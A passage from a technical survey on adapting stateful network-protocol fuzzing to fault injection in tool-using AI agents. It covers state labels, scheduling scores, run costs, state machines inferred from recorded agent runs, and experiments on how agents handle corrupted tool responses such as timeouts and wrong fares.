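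| Altered message | a request, such as PASS foo | a tool response, such as a fare |
| Observed output | the server's response codes | the agent's next tool calls, the tools' unaltered responses to them, and the final message to the user |
| Prefix | requests that bring the server to the chosen state | the recorded run up to the altered response |
| Suffix | the remaining recorded requests | whatever the agent does next |
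| Reset | stop the server and run a clean-up script | start a new conversation, and restore the tools' data and the agent's stored notes |
| Failure check | a crash | a check of the outcome, such as exactly one booking for the right flight |

The suffix, the part of the sequence that follows the altered message, changes most when the method is carried over to agents. AFLNet can send STOR and LIST after a wrong password because it already has those requests, but a tester can't script what an agent does after receiving a wrong fare, because that is the behaviour under test.

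The failure check is also harder to write. A server should never crash, whatever it receives, but the right outcome for an agent depends on the fault. If the booking tool stays down, the best possible run ends with no ticket and an honest message to the user. A check for exactly one booking would count that run as a failure.

### What tool responses can signal

AFLNet uses response codes from the program under test to choose where to alter a session and to detect new behaviour. In an agent run, the responses come from the tools, so they are less direct evidence about the agent.

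Before the tester injects a fault, it hardly matters who produced the tool responses. If a fare search fails and two airport lookups then succeed, the tester can tell that the agent is recovering from an error, use that as a label, and decide whether to inject a fault there.

When recording states after a fault, the tester has to leave out the corrupted response. Suppose the tester replaces a booking confirmation with an error text that no earlier run contained. A fuzzer that labelled this text like any other response would record a new state and save the run, even if the agent ignored the error. With a thousand different error texts, it could save a thousand runs in which the agent did nothing new. BLEEM avoids this problem by leaving its own altered messages out of its graph.

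Tool responses that the fuzzer leaves unaltered later in the run are better evidence, but they can still result from the earlier fault. If the fuzzer corrupts a booking number, for example, the invoice tool will probably return a genuine "booking not found" error. The fuzzer may not have seen a successful booking followed by a failed invoice before, but the agent has only passed on the number it received, as it would in a normal run. The agent's response to the error is more informative, because it might look up the booking, book again, or tell the user that the invoice is on its way.

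The signal therefore has to include the agent's calls. After a timeout on the booking tool, one agent may check whether the booking went through, and another may book again. Both calls can succeed, so the response status alone doesn't distinguish the careful agent from the one that may have bought two tickets. An agent may also give up and write to the user, leaving no more tool responses to observe. A fuzzer can handle this by treating the final message as another kind of call.

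Some failures don't produce a new sequence of calls and call outcomes. If the agent accepts a false fare and quotes it to the user, the sequence is the same as in a normal run. The tester therefore has to check the result of every run, including those the fuzzer would otherwise discard.

### Compressing a state that is mostly visible

A client can't see the state a server keeps in memory, but a tester can see much more of an agent's state. The application sends the model the whole conversation at each step, so the transcript contains most of what determines the next call, apart from the randomness in the model's choice of words. The rest is in the databases and files that the tools read and change, and in any notes the agent keeps between runs. A tester who runs the tools can read most of this, but some providers withhold part of the model's reasoning, and an outside service, such as a real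 airline, keeps its own records.

The main difficulty is compressing an agent's transcript into useful state labels. A label has to recur, or the fuzzer can't collect counts for it. It also has to separate situations in which the same fault would have different effects. Liu, Shen and Zhou warn of state explosion on complex servers, where the fuzzer finds so many states that choosing among them becomes difficult. Using an agent's full transcript as the label would cause this almost immediately, because the transcript grows with every call.

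Agent testers have one advantage in judging their labels. According to *StateAFL*, the accuracy of inferred server states is hard to measure because there is no ground truth to compare them with. In a simulated shop, a tester can compare the database contents at all the points that share a label. If one label covers both an order that has shipped and one that hasn't, the label may be too coarse.

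### A booking agent with four tools

Take a simplified booking task with four tools: fare search, airport lookup, booking and invoice. Each response is a success, an error or an empty result. A normal run might look like this:

fare/error → airport/success → airport/success → fare/success → book/success → invoice/success

The number of labels depends on how much the tester keeps:

| Label | Possible labels | Weakness |
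|---|---|---|
| Status only | 3 | a booking looks the same as an airport lookup |
| Tool and status | 12 | an affordable fare looks the same as one over budget |
| All tool-and-status pairs so far | about 3 million after six calls | one extra lookup changes every later label |
| Full text | practically unlimited | labels almost never recur |

With status only, five of the six responses in this run get the same label, much like the replies of a web server.

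Combining four tools with three statuses gives 12 labels and 144 ordered pairs, including a label followed by itself. A fuzzer can keep a count for each pair, and some pairs may never occur. But a $560 fare and a $2,400 fare both become fare/success, even though only the second exceeds the user's $2,000 limit. The tester could add "over budget" to the label, but would then have to write such rules for each task, much as AFLNet's users write rules for each protocol.

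AFLNetLegion's labels, which include all the codes so far, would separate a fare search that succeeded at once from one that succeeded after an error. However, six responses with 12 possible codes each can form about three million (12⁶) sequences. Looking up one extra airport would also change the agent's label at every later step, even if nothing else had changed.

With the full text, a new booking number or a slightly different message would make a run look new, so the fuzzer would keep nearly every run and few states would have a count above one.

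AFL's method of compressing loops would also help here. Watkins (2026), in a thesis on protocol fuzzing, explains that AFL sorts the number of times a run crosses a branch into ranges, such as 4–7, 8–15 and 16–31. AFL keeps an input only if it produces a count in a new range. For an agent, five searches for the same fare would then count the same as six, but 20 would fall in a different range.

### One round with AFLNet's score

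The following round is an illustration with invented counts, not a published system. It uses the tool-and-status labels and AFLNet's score, which rises with a state's discoveries and falls as the fuzzer selects the state more often. Suppose the fuzzer has completed about a hundred faulty runs, with one fault per selection, and is choosing between two states:

| State | Exercised | Selected | Discoveries | Score | Chance of selection |
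|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fare/success | 99 | 12 | 1 | 614 | 31% |
| book/success | 63 | 4 | 3 | 1,387 | 69% |

The round then goes as follows:

1. The fuzzer selects book/success and picks a saved run that reaches it.
2. It restores that run up to the successful booking. The agent continues from there and calls the invoice tool.
3. The fuzzer replaces the invoice tool's response with a timeout error.
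4. The agent assumes that the booking failed and books again. It gets a second booking number, requests the invoice for it and tells the user that everything is done.
5. The fuzzer checks the database, finds two tickets and records a failure.

The fuzzer wrote the timeout itself, so it doesn't add that response to the graph as a state. It draws an arrow from the last genuine label before the fault to the first one after it, and notes the fault on the arrow. The new arrow is book/success → book/success, which no earlier run contained. It counts as a discovery because the agent made the second booking call and the real tool answered it. The counts for book/success rise to 64, 5 and 4, and its score rises to 1,523. Its chance of selection against fare/success is now 71%.

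Unlike a crashed server, an agent that has bought two tickets can carry on, so this fuzzer should also keep the failed run as a seed, which AFLNet does not do. In a later round, the fuzzer could make the second invoice request time out as well and check whether the agent buys a third ticket. A tester who always injects a single fault into a normal run would never test that situation.

Many failed runs will have the same cause, so the tester also needs a way to group them. According to Watkins, AFL treats a crash as new if the run took a branch that other crashing runs didn't, or skipped one that they took. Applied to an agent's calls, this rule would separate a double booking from a missing invoice. But it would group a ticket to the wrong city with a wrongly quoted price if the agent made the same calls in both runs.

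The fuzzer must also choose what kind of fault to inject. *A Survey of Protocol Fuzzing* (2024) uses the term "hierarchical" for methods that choose a state first and then use an ordinary scheduling method within it. For an agent, the second step would choose among faults such as a timeout, a changed number and a missing field. Keeping a separate count for every combination of state and fault would leave little data for each, because 12 labels and AgentCheck's 12 types of fault would make 144 combinations.

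AFLNet's score may not be the best rule for so few runs. Watkins describes Thompson sampling, a method for bandit problems that keeps a probability distribution for each option's chance of success, draws a random value from each distribution, and picks the option with the highest value. The fault fare/success led to one discovery in 12 tries. AFLNet's score would pick it 31% of the time, while Thompson sampling, in its standard form for successes and failures, would pick it less than 1% of the time. Watkins also notes that Thompson sampling handles delayed results better than confidence-bound rules, which include AFLNetLegion's formula. That would help a tester who runs many agents at once and has to choose new faults before the earlier runs finish.

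However, standard Thompson sampling assumes that an option's chance of success stays the same. Borcherding and colleagues point out that a fuzzer gets credit for a discovery only once, so its rewards shrink as testing goes on. A rule that gives up on an option so readily could also miss a rare but serious failure there.

### The cost of a run

AFLNet performs roughly 20 runs per second, or about 1.7 million a day. Liu and colleagues consider this slow because fuzzers for stateless programs perform hundreds of times as many. Watkins attributes the delay to the network connection, switching between processes, and starting and stopping the server.

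Snapshots remove much of this delay. *SnapFuzz* (Andronidis and Cadar, 2022) takes a snapshot of the server once it has started, so each test can begin from there. It also keeps the server's files in memory and discards any changes after each run, so clean-up scripts aren't needed. It signals AFLNet when the server is ready for the next message, so AFLNet doesn't have to wait a fixed time. A million runs on LightFTP took 34 minutes instead of 35.5 hours, with AFLNet's fuzzing method unchanged.

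Schumilo, Aschermann and colleagues (2021), in *Nyx-Net*, run the program under test in a virtual machine and restore the whole machine after each test, including its files and databases. Nyx-Net can also take a second snapshot partway through an exchange. If an exchange has 120 messages, it can send the first 100 once, save the machine, and then test many variants of the last 20. The table shows the number of runs per second on three servers:

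| Server | AFLNet | Nyx-Net, snapshot before the first message only | Nyx-Net, frequent snapshots partway through |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightFTP | 6.1 | 1,557 | 2,041 |
| OpenSSH | 23.6 | 136 | 830 |
| forked-daapd | 0.4 | 13.0 | 13.6 |

Most of the gain on LightFTP comes from not having to restart the server. Snapshots taken partway through an exchange add less because, as Schumilo and colleagues explain, the recorded exchanges in this benchmark usually have fewer than five messages. On OpenSSH, these snapshots still made testing six times faster.

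Agent runs take much longer than AFLNet's. DeepSeek V4 Pro took 141 minutes on a typical solved terminal task, and AFLNet would complete about 169,000 runs in that time. Even if a short booking run took three minutes, a tester running one agent at a time would get 480 runs a day.

Snapshots would help less with agents than with protocol servers. On LightFTP, Nyx-Net ran more than 300 times as many tests per second as AFLNet. An agent tester can restore the state before a fault without rerunning the model, by starting a new conversation from the saved transcript and restoring the environment and stored notes. But the model still has to generate everything after the fault. If faults are equally likely at every step, and faulty runs are as long as normal ones, this saves about half the time on average. The 141-minute task would take about 70 minutes, which allows 20 runs a day instead of ten.

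Faults late in a run take the least computation to test because little of the run remains. Nyx-Net's most aggressive policy starts at the end of an exchange and moves its snapshot one message earlier whenever 50 tests in a row find nothing new. With an agent, starting at the end could waste many runs on faults that affect only the closing message.

Replaying recorded tool responses, as AgentCheck does, avoids running the tools again, but the model must still regenerate the steps before the fault and may make a different call along the way. Starting from a saved transcript avoids regenerating those steps and makes the run repeatable up to the fault, as AFLNet requires of a server, although the agent may behave differently afterward each time. The transcript should come from the same agent, or the test may start in a situation that the agent would never reach on its own.

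Neither method can undo a real payment or a sent email, so the tester needs a simulation or a test account for tools with effects like these.

### What the argument assumes

Borcherding and colleagues list three assumptions behind their method of choosing states. The program has a known, deterministic state machine, every state is reachable from the start, and the fuzzer can put the program into the state it chooses. Saved transcripts largely satisfy the last two. The first is doubtful for agents, because a label such as book/success only approximates the real state. Using the method on agents also depends on the following:

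- Different runs have to pass through the same labels often enough for the fuzzer to learn from its counts.
- The label has to predict the effect of a fault better than the step number or the name of the tool does. Results from servers give reason for caution. In Schumilo and colleagues' tests on 13 servers, a version of AFLNet without state tracking covered between 3.1% less and 4.8% more code than the standard version.
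- States that have led to discoveries have to keep leading to new ones for a while, because AFLNet's score favours them.
- New sequences of calls have to lead to failures more often than familiar ones do. An agent may vary its calls even without a fault, so the tester needs normal runs for comparison.
- The outcome check has to remain valid after a fault, including when the fault makes the task impossible.
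- The guidance has to pay off within hundreds or thousands of runs, far fewer than AFLNet completes in a day.

A direct test would give a state-guided fuzzer and one that places faults at random the same number of runs, and compare how many distinct failures each finds. Watkins cites a recommendation of at least ten trials per fuzzer, because results vary widely by chance. At 480 three-minute runs per trial, the comparison would take 9,600 runs, or 20 days with one agent running at a time.

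## Studies that recover state machines from recorded agent runs

Researchers have published thousands of recorded agent runs, so a tester can check, without injecting any faults, whether different runs pass through the same labels often enough to count. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) builds state machines from 12 public datasets, including customer service, software repair, web browsing and desktop work. The machines have only 7 to 43 states, so the labels do recur, but the number of states is small mainly because of how Cho and colleagues define a state.

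### From messages to symbols

The method first reduces each message in a run to a short symbol. If the message contains a tool call, the symbol is the tool's name. Otherwise it is an action tag, such as a click, or the command in a block of code. A message with none of these gets the sender's role and the type of content, such as "user:text". The datasets have between 6 and 42 different symbols. Some needed grouping by hand. For SWE-agent, a set of 2,000 software-repair runs, the researchers sorted 175 raw commands into seven categories.

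In the customer-service data, every tool response gets the same symbol, "tool:text", whatever it contains. The simplified booking run, in which the first fare query fails, would become:

user:text → fare → tool:text → airport → tool:text → airport → tool:text → fare → tool:text → book → tool:text → invoice → tool:text → assistant:text

The failed fare query looks just like the successful one. Only the agent's next call, to the airport lookup, hints that something went wrong.

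### Merging by last activity

The next step is to combine all the symbol sequences into a prefix tree, where runs that begin the same way share a path from the root and branch off where they first differ. The tree reproduces every recorded run, but it has no loops and grows with almost every new run. In the SWE-agent data, 82% of runs followed a path that no other run shared, so late in a run, a label that includes the whole history would rarely match one from another run.

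Cho and colleagues then merge all tree nodes that runs enter through the same symbol. They call these symbols activities. If κ(*q*) is the activity on the arrow into node *q*, two nodes merge under this rule:

*q* ~ *q*′ if and only if κ(*q*) = κ(*q*′)

For the run user → search → edit → search → execute, the tree has two search nodes, one after "user" and one after "edit". Merging them creates a loop from search to edit and back. Every node except the root has exactly one incoming activity, so the merged machine always has one state per activity plus a start state, or |*Q*| = |*A*| + 1. The booking run has seven different symbols, so its machine has eight states.

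The number of states therefore follows directly from the number of symbols the researchers chose, and is not a discovery about agents. AFLNet builds its graph of response codes in the same way.

The machines fit new runs closely. Replay fitness, the share of a run's symbols that the machine can follow, averaged at least 0.997 on every dataset for runs that weren't used to build it. In tests on eight datasets, the machines also rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of real sequences whose symbols the researchers had shuffled.

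Merging states loses information about the agent's earlier steps. After any tool response in the booking run, the machine is in the state "tool:text", whether the agent has just booked a flight or looked up an airport. A fault injector could use the state just before the response arrives, which is the tool's name, but that state doesn't show whether earlier calls succeeded.

In the SWE-agent recordings, uncertainty about the next symbol is 2.16 bits without any history, 1.06 bits given the last symbol, and 0.80 bits given the last two. For comparison, a coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. A third symbol hardly helps. Two symbols are enough to hold the latest call and its response, so a tool-and-status label may keep most of the useful history, provided that the response's symbol includes its status.

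### State counts and failure prediction

Nine of the datasets have labels for success or failure that are suitable for prediction. The table compares the number of states under three ways of merging the prefix tree, and gives the accuracy of a classifier that predicts failure:

| Dataset | Runs | States, last activity | States, Alergia | States, RPNI | Failure prediction (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
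| tau2-bench telecom | 1,824 | 43 | 75 | 63,897 | 0.941 |
| WebArena (web tasks) | 8,337 | 25 | 149 | 382 | 0.903 |
| ATBench (agent safety) | 1,000 | 15 | 15 | 899 | 0.894 |
| AgentNet (desktop) | 5,000 | 25 | 45 | 62,495 | 0.890 |
| tau2-bench airline | 800 | 18 | 23 | 6,506 | 0.864 |
| SWE-agent (software repair) | 2,000 | 25 | 35 | 59,510 | 0.799 |
| tau2-bench retail | 1,824 | 19 | 25 | 14,249 | 0.779 |
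| OSWorld (desktop) | 2,166 | 27 | 31 | 38,232 | 0.774 |
| SWE-smith (software repair) | 500 | 10 | 10 | 11,631 | 0.703 |

RPNI, an older algorithm, needs examples of invalid sequences to decide which nodes it can safely merge. Recorded runs contain none, so it left most of the tree unmerged. The researchers also stopped it after 120 seconds on most datasets, so its very high state counts are partly due to unfinished merging. Alergia, which merges nodes if the runs continue from them in statistically similar ways, is a fairer comparison. It produced between one and six times as many states as merging by last activity.

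When an inferred state machine has too many states, each one is visited too rarely to give reliable statistics. On SWE-agent runs, predicting the next symbol from the states RPNI inferred worked worse than ignoring the history and using overall symbol frequencies. A fuzzer's scores for those states would be unreliable for the same reason.

AUROC is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. It is the same calculation as the effect size Â₁₂, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier's inputs are how often a run visits each state, message lengths, error rates and how surprising each transition is.

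The graph adds little to these predictions. On SWE-agent, a simple classifier scored 0.813 with features calculated for each state, and 0.793 with only symbol counts, pair counts and summary statistics such as the run's length. On tau2-bench telecom, a small neural network scored 0.969 with the per-state features and 0.962 without them.

A state that predicts failure may also be a poor place to inject a fault. If most runs that reach it fail anyway, the agent may already have gone wrong by then, and a fault would reveal little. A state from which the agent nearly always succeeds could be a better target.

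A fuzzer might still use such predictions to stop runs early when they are likely to fail. Cho and colleagues tested a monitor that did this on SWE-agent runs, stopping them 32% of the way through on average. Of the runs it stopped, 85.9% were failures, but 84.3% of all SWE-agent runs fail, so the monitor was hardly better than stopping runs at random.

### One machine for four models

The tau2-bench datasets, from a successor to τ-bench, contain runs by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same tasks. Cho and colleagues built one state machine per dataset from all four models' runs, and each machine replayed each model's runs with a fitness of 1.000. They conclude that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the machine's graph more than the model does.

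That test was easy to pass because the machine was built from runs by every model. When the researchers built a machine from one model's runs and replayed the other models' runs on it, average fitness was 0.962 on airline tasks, 0.972 on retail and 0.990 on telecom. The overlap is still large, but each model makes some transitions that another doesn't. The symbols also make agreement more likely, since all four models have the same tools and every response becomes "tool:text".

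If the tools and tasks mostly determine which transitions appear in the state machine, a new transition is weak evidence about the agent. For example, any competent model will book the flight before it requests the invoice. How often each transition occurs is more informative about the model. A failure classifier trained on one model's runs averaged 0.877 AUROC on that model and 0.786 on the others.

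In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran 24 models in three coding agents and tried to identify each model from its behaviour. When the harness (the software around the model) stayed the same, they were right 91% to 99% of the time. Some test runs included a temporary failure that the agent had to recover from, so reactions to faults may be part of what distinguishes the models. But each identification combined six runs, and only some of those involved such a failure.

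Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, correctly identified the agent behind a coding run 85.7% of the time from its sequence of actions, compared with 11.1% by chance. Reading one file after another made up 60% of Claude 4's transitions, five times the baseline. Two harnesses were also almost perfectly identifiable, and the hardest pair of agents to tell apart, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, shared a harness. *Known By Their Actions* (2026), a study of web-browsing agents, also cautions that a recorded run reflects the combination of model and harness.

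On tau2-bench, the state machines built from successful runs and from failed runs had identical structures and differed only in how often the agent made each transition. A fuzzer for agents should therefore watch for changes in transition frequency as well as for new transitions. AFLNet's rule of keeping inputs that produce new behavior would miss many failures.

SWE-agent is an apparent exception, since its successful runs used nine states and its failed runs used all 25. The gap may reflect sample size, because the dataset has about five times as many failures as successes and a larger sample will contain more rare states. The 16 extra states all came from unusual tool output.

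### How many clean runs a tester needs

A stable graph is useful for fault injection because it makes changes easier to notice. Cho and colleagues derive a bound on the number of runs needed to observe the whole graph, which a tester can use to decide when to attribute a new transition to a fault.

Suppose a transition appears in a fraction *p* of normal runs. The chance that *N* independent runs all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is at most e^(−*Np*). If the graph has *r* transitions and each appears in at least a fraction p_min of runs, the chance of missing any of them is at most *r* × e^(−*N* × p_min). Setting a limit of δ on that chance gives:

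*N* ≥ (1/p_min) ln(*r*/δ)

SWE-agent's graph has 51 transitions. With p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 100 × ln(1,020), or about 693 runs. At three minutes per run, a tester could collect them in about 35 hours, or use existing logs. The number of runs depends mostly on p_min. For transitions that appear in at least 5% of runs, 139 runs are enough, but lowering that threshold to 0.1% raises the number to 6,928. Real runs aren't fully independent, and Cho and colleagues found that this raises the requirement by about 11%, to roughly 770 runs in the main example.

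If a transition appears only after a fault, even after that many clean runs, then probably either the fault caused it or it occurs in fewer than 1% of normal runs. The second possibility matters because there may be many rare transitions. If there are 20, each with an independent 0.5% chance of appearing, about one normal run in ten will contain at least one. In the SWE-agent data, rare commands continued to appear until about the 1,200th run, well past 693.

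Repeating the fault helps distinguish the two explanations. If a transition has less than a 1% chance of appearing in a normal run, the chance of seeing it in two or more of ten repeats by accident is under 0.5%. But a transition that is rare overall may be common after one prefix, so the tester should also continue the same saved run ten times without the fault.

To remove noise, Cho and colleagues drop any transition that appears only once in the data, unless it is the only way out of its state. A tester should instead keep every transition in the baseline. The bound guarantees only that a transition appears at least once, so the filter can remove a normal transition that the tester would later mistake for the effect of a fault.

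### ATLAS: labels that include the response

Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, keep more of each tool response by having a language model label it. Their agent tests computer security by typing commands and reading the output. They recorded 20 runs in each of 12 scenarios, with at most 20 steps per run. The labelling has three stages:

1. The model reads all the runs from a scenario and proposes categories for the agent's actions and for the responses, which the paper calls observations. A response category states how useful the output was and what it concerned.
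2. The model merges categories that mean the same thing.
3. It goes through each run again and assigns every step a pair of labels, one for the action and one for the response.

In the booking task, a model might give an over-budget fare its own label without the tester having to write a rule for it.

ATLAS then uses Alergia to turn the labelled runs into a Markov chain, a state machine with a probability on each transition. Unlike methods that merge states by last activity, Alergia can keep two states with the same label separate if the runs continue differently from them. For example, finding a fare immediately and finding one after an error could remain separate states if the agent tends to behave differently after each.

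The finer states come from very little data. One scenario produced a chain with 57 states and another a chain with 41, each from no more than 400 steps, so states averaged at most about seven visits in the first chain and ten in the second. A transition that occurs in one run out of ten also has a 12% chance of never appearing in twenty runs.

A fuzzer would need to assign labels during a run, and ATLAS shows that a small model can do this. In one experiment, the researchers used the chain to guide weaker agents. After each step, a small model matched the latest action and response to the existing categories, and the system used the match to locate the agent in the chain and suggest the next action. An agent using a 14-billion-parameter model succeeded in 23 of 60 runs with this guidance and in one of 60 without it.

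This is evidence that the labels contain useful information, but it doesn't show how accurate they are. A written guide produced from the same chain led to 13 successes. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues think small models struggle to keep track of multi-step instructions, so some of the remaining gain may come from suggesting one step at a time.

Labels from different models may not be interchangeable. Oderinwale tested four language models as classifiers of agent behaviour and found that models from different families agreed barely more often than chance. The task differed from ATLAS's, which supplies a shared list of categories, but a fuzzer that switched labelling models partway through testing could wrongly record a change in wording as new behaviour.

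Fixed rules avoid this problem. TraceToChain, the method in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), can describe each step by the type of tool, whether the call is a retry, and any error code. It groups similar steps into states and tests whether the current state alone predicts the next one or whether the previous state also matters. A tester could use the same check to decide whether tool-and-status labels need more history. The method has been validated only on controlled data, and the paper leaves raw runs from SWE-bench and τ-bench for later work.

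### Choosing tests from a graph

None of these studies used its graph to choose which tool response to corrupt. A recording contains only the agent's reaction to the response it received. It can show that agents often call the invoice tool after booking, but not what an agent would do if that call timed out.

The closest experiment alters the user's messages instead. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentEval, which exchanges messages with a customer-service agent and uses a language model to label each of the agent's replies. It joins the labels into a graph in the same way as Cho and colleagues do. For each state, it generates tests that lead the conversation there and then break the expected pattern, for example by confirming a cancellation before the agent has asked for confirmation.

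For three of the four agents, AgentEval built each graph from 12 conversations of up to six turns. The graphs averaged 30 to 43 states, so each state had about two visits. That is too few to score states the way AFLNet does, and AgentEval instead works through the states in turn.

Lin and colleagues compared this with choosing a random turn from the same conversations. They counted the distinct boundaries each method tested, meaning points where the agent must check something before it proceeds. They also checked by hand which failures were real. The table gives averages per repetition, over five repetitions:

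| Agent | Boundaries, graph | Boundaries, random turn | Confirmed faults, graph | Confirmed faults, random turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0 | 31.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Retail | 42.6 | 31.6 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Telecom | 38.8 | 28.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Banking | 42.4 | 36.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Across the four agents, using the graph increased the number of boundaries tested by 34%, but confirmed faults per repetition rose only from 7.8 to 8.6. That difference could be chance, because there were so few faults and so much variation between repetitions. Similarly, AFLNet's state feedback found many more transitions in servers but covered hardly any more code.

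Lin and colleagues also made tools return or write wrong data to see whether existing tests would detect the faults. They picked the tools from tests that the agent had already passed, not by scoring states in the graph. The tests detected an average of 17 of the 29 tool faults. In the retail shop, the tests detected fewer than half, partly because the agent often worked out the correct value from the rest of the conversation. Sometimes the agent identified the tool's result as wrong and transferred the customer to a person.

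## Experiments that inject faults into tool responses

Fault-injection experiments show how an agent reacts to a corrupted tool response, which recorded runs can't show. Each experiment needs a rule for choosing which response to corrupt. The published experiments select the response at random, at a fixed point in the run, by tool name, or by hand.

### How the experiments choose a response

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) injects faults at random, with a 17.5% chance at each tool call in the setting used for its main tests. Longer runs therefore tend to contain more faults. With five calls, 38% of runs contain no fault and 21% contain two or more. When a run with several faults fails, it is hard to tell which fault caused the failure.

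The results from this setup are too limited to rank the faults by harm. Gupta calls rate limits (errors for making too many requests) the most harmful type because 75 of 80 runs succeeded with them, compared with 79 of 80 with timeouts. The two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are also several generations old.

Kraishan's fixed point depends on the number of user messages, and it comes early because agents usually make more than one call per message. The median fault occurred at step 3, and 42% occurred at step 1 or 2, although the reference solutions have a median of seven calls.

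*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolMaze, a benchmark that ties each fault to a tool. If several tools can do the same job, the fault affects whichever one the agent calls first, and the others keep working. An agent therefore can't avoid the fault by picking a different tool at the start. This is the closest of the four rules to a state label, because it identifies a point in the run by the job the agent is trying to do. But the rule doesn't depend on the results of earlier calls, and it isn't adjusted using earlier tests.

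In AgentCheck, the workbench by Mazumder and Lia, the developer chooses the type of fault, the tool, and the call to that tool that will fail. This works well for reproducing a known failure, but the developer has to guess where unknown failures might be.

### Loud and quiet faults

Kraishan tested six models on 24 tasks in simulated environments, including a file system, a stock-trading service and a travel-booking service. The models were a reasoning and an ordinary version from each of three families: Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3. Each model attempted every task twice under each of five conditions. The two Claude models then repeated the set with an extra line in the prompt, which brought the total to 1,920 runs.

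To measure whether an agent noticed a fault, a language model read the tool call, the response and what the agent wrote next, without being told whether there had been a fault. It agreed with a human coder on 86% of the 92 runs that both had labelled. The table shows the results, where "same end state" means that the environment finished exactly as it did in a separate run without a fault:

| Condition | Fault occurred | Agent treated the response as a problem | Same end state | Extra steps |
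|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | – | 26.8% | 63.3% | – |
| Timeout | 99% | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.53 |
| Missing tool | 71% | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.47 |
| Renamed parameter | 74% | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.85 |
| Wrong value | 97% | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.56 |

The first three faults are loud, and overall the agents treated 91.3% of them as problems, compared with 58.8% of the quiet faults. The 58.8% figure overstates how often the agents noticed the wrong value, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of the fault-free runs where the call had succeeded. The fairest comparison is between timeouts and wrong values, since both occurred at a median of step 2, and the gap there is also about 33 percentage points.

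Mazumder and Lia found a similar gap with five agents and 120 scenarios. The agents passed 92% of the scenarios with faults such as timeouts and refused permissions, but only 48% of those with stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. Automatic retries raised the weakest agent's score on timeouts from three to ten out of ten, but its score on stale data stayed at three or four whichever fix the researchers tried. Software around the model can handle some explicit faults, but a retry can't help if nothing signals that the first response was wrong.

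In Kraishan's experiment, agents didn't clearly do better when they noticed a fault. They reached the clean end state in 55.6% of the runs where they noticed the fault and 55.7% of those where they didn't, but that comparison mixes different types of fault. For the same type of fault, agents that noticed it did somewhat better, but the advantage was no longer statistically significant once the analysis also accounted for the model.

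The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary models from the same families. They were also 10.4 points more likely to "replan", which Kraishan defines as following the faulty call with a different one. An agent that accepts a wrong value and moves on to its next task meets this definition, so the two results may partly reflect the same behaviour.

### The limits of error status as a label

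A label made up of the tool's name and the call's status changes when the call returns an error, but stays the same when it returns a wrong value. The label therefore reflects the faults that agents usually notice but misses many that they overlook.

In Kraishan's runs, a missing tool or renamed parameter added 1.5 to 1.9 steps on average, while a wrong value added about 0.6. Extra steps give a fuzzer more chances to see a new sequence of calls and save the run, which could bias it toward obvious faults even if it ignores the error messages it writes.

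Checking the final database can miss the same failures. Wrong values hardly changed how often runs reached the clean end state. Kraishan explains that a value the agent only reads may affect its report to the user without changing the environment.

The agents in the AgentCheck tests did worst when a tool returned an empty result without an error, passing 21 of 50 such scenarios. A simple label that separates "empty" from "success" would be enough to record this quiet fault. For a changed fare, the fuzzer would need a different signal, such as whether the false number appears in a later tool call or in the final message.

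### Two clean runs can end differently

Agents behave far less repeatably than AFLNet needs a server to. When Kraishan ran the same model on the same task twice without injecting a fault, the two runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Agreement ranged from 84.4% for the ordinary Claude model to 41.7% for both DeepSeek models and the Qwen3 reasoning model.

A fuzzer that kept every faulty run whose end state differed from that of one clean run would therefore also keep about 37% of runs in which nothing had gone wrong. Only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery. The other three faults lowered it by about three or four percentage points, which is within normal variation.

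A tester can also use these numbers to estimate how many runs are needed. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, it takes about 68 faulty and 68 clean runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop as large as the one from a missing tool. For a drop as small as the one from a timeout, it takes about 2,700 of each. At three minutes per run, the first test would take seven hours and the second 11 days. A fuzzer can't spend that long on every state and fault, so it would have to look for large effects or for failures that are obvious from a single run, such as a double booking.

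Continuing from a saved transcript would remove the variation that arises before the fault, though the experiment doesn't show how large that variation is. It would also avoid wasted runs. The missing-tool and renamed-parameter faults took effect only when the agent called a particular tool from the reference solution, and in more than a quarter of runs it never did. These two faults account for 211 of the 226 runs that Kraishan had to discard. A fuzzer could instead start from a transcript in which the agent is about to use that tool. Its results would then apply only to runs in which the agent chooses the tool, as Kraishan's do after the discards.

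Mazumder and Lia got much more stable results than Kraishan. They reran 36 scenarios with recorded tool responses and reached the same verdicts. Their agents ran at temperature 0, which makes a model's output less random, while Kraishan's ran at 1. Their measure is also less strict, because two runs can both pass while leaving the environment in different states.

The most drastic solution is to record the model's output and replay it. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) replayed 96 responses from two models so that every version of the surrounding software received the same proposed actions. Xu then interrupted these actions, in some tests by crashing the software after an update took effect but before the software recorded the result. Across 200 crash and replay tests, simple versions repeated the action 117 times, while a version that recorded each action and could recognize repeats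 never did.

That tests the software cleanly but leaves out the agent's reaction. It does show that a double booking after a lost confirmation isn't always the model's fault, and that a developer may be able to prevent it without retraining the model.

### When the agent sees the contradiction

Even when a fuzzer injects the planned fault at the planned point, the result can be ambiguous. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) injected four kinds of quiet fault into the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench. They recorded 1,191 faulty runs with five models, testing each model only on tasks it had first solved without a fault.

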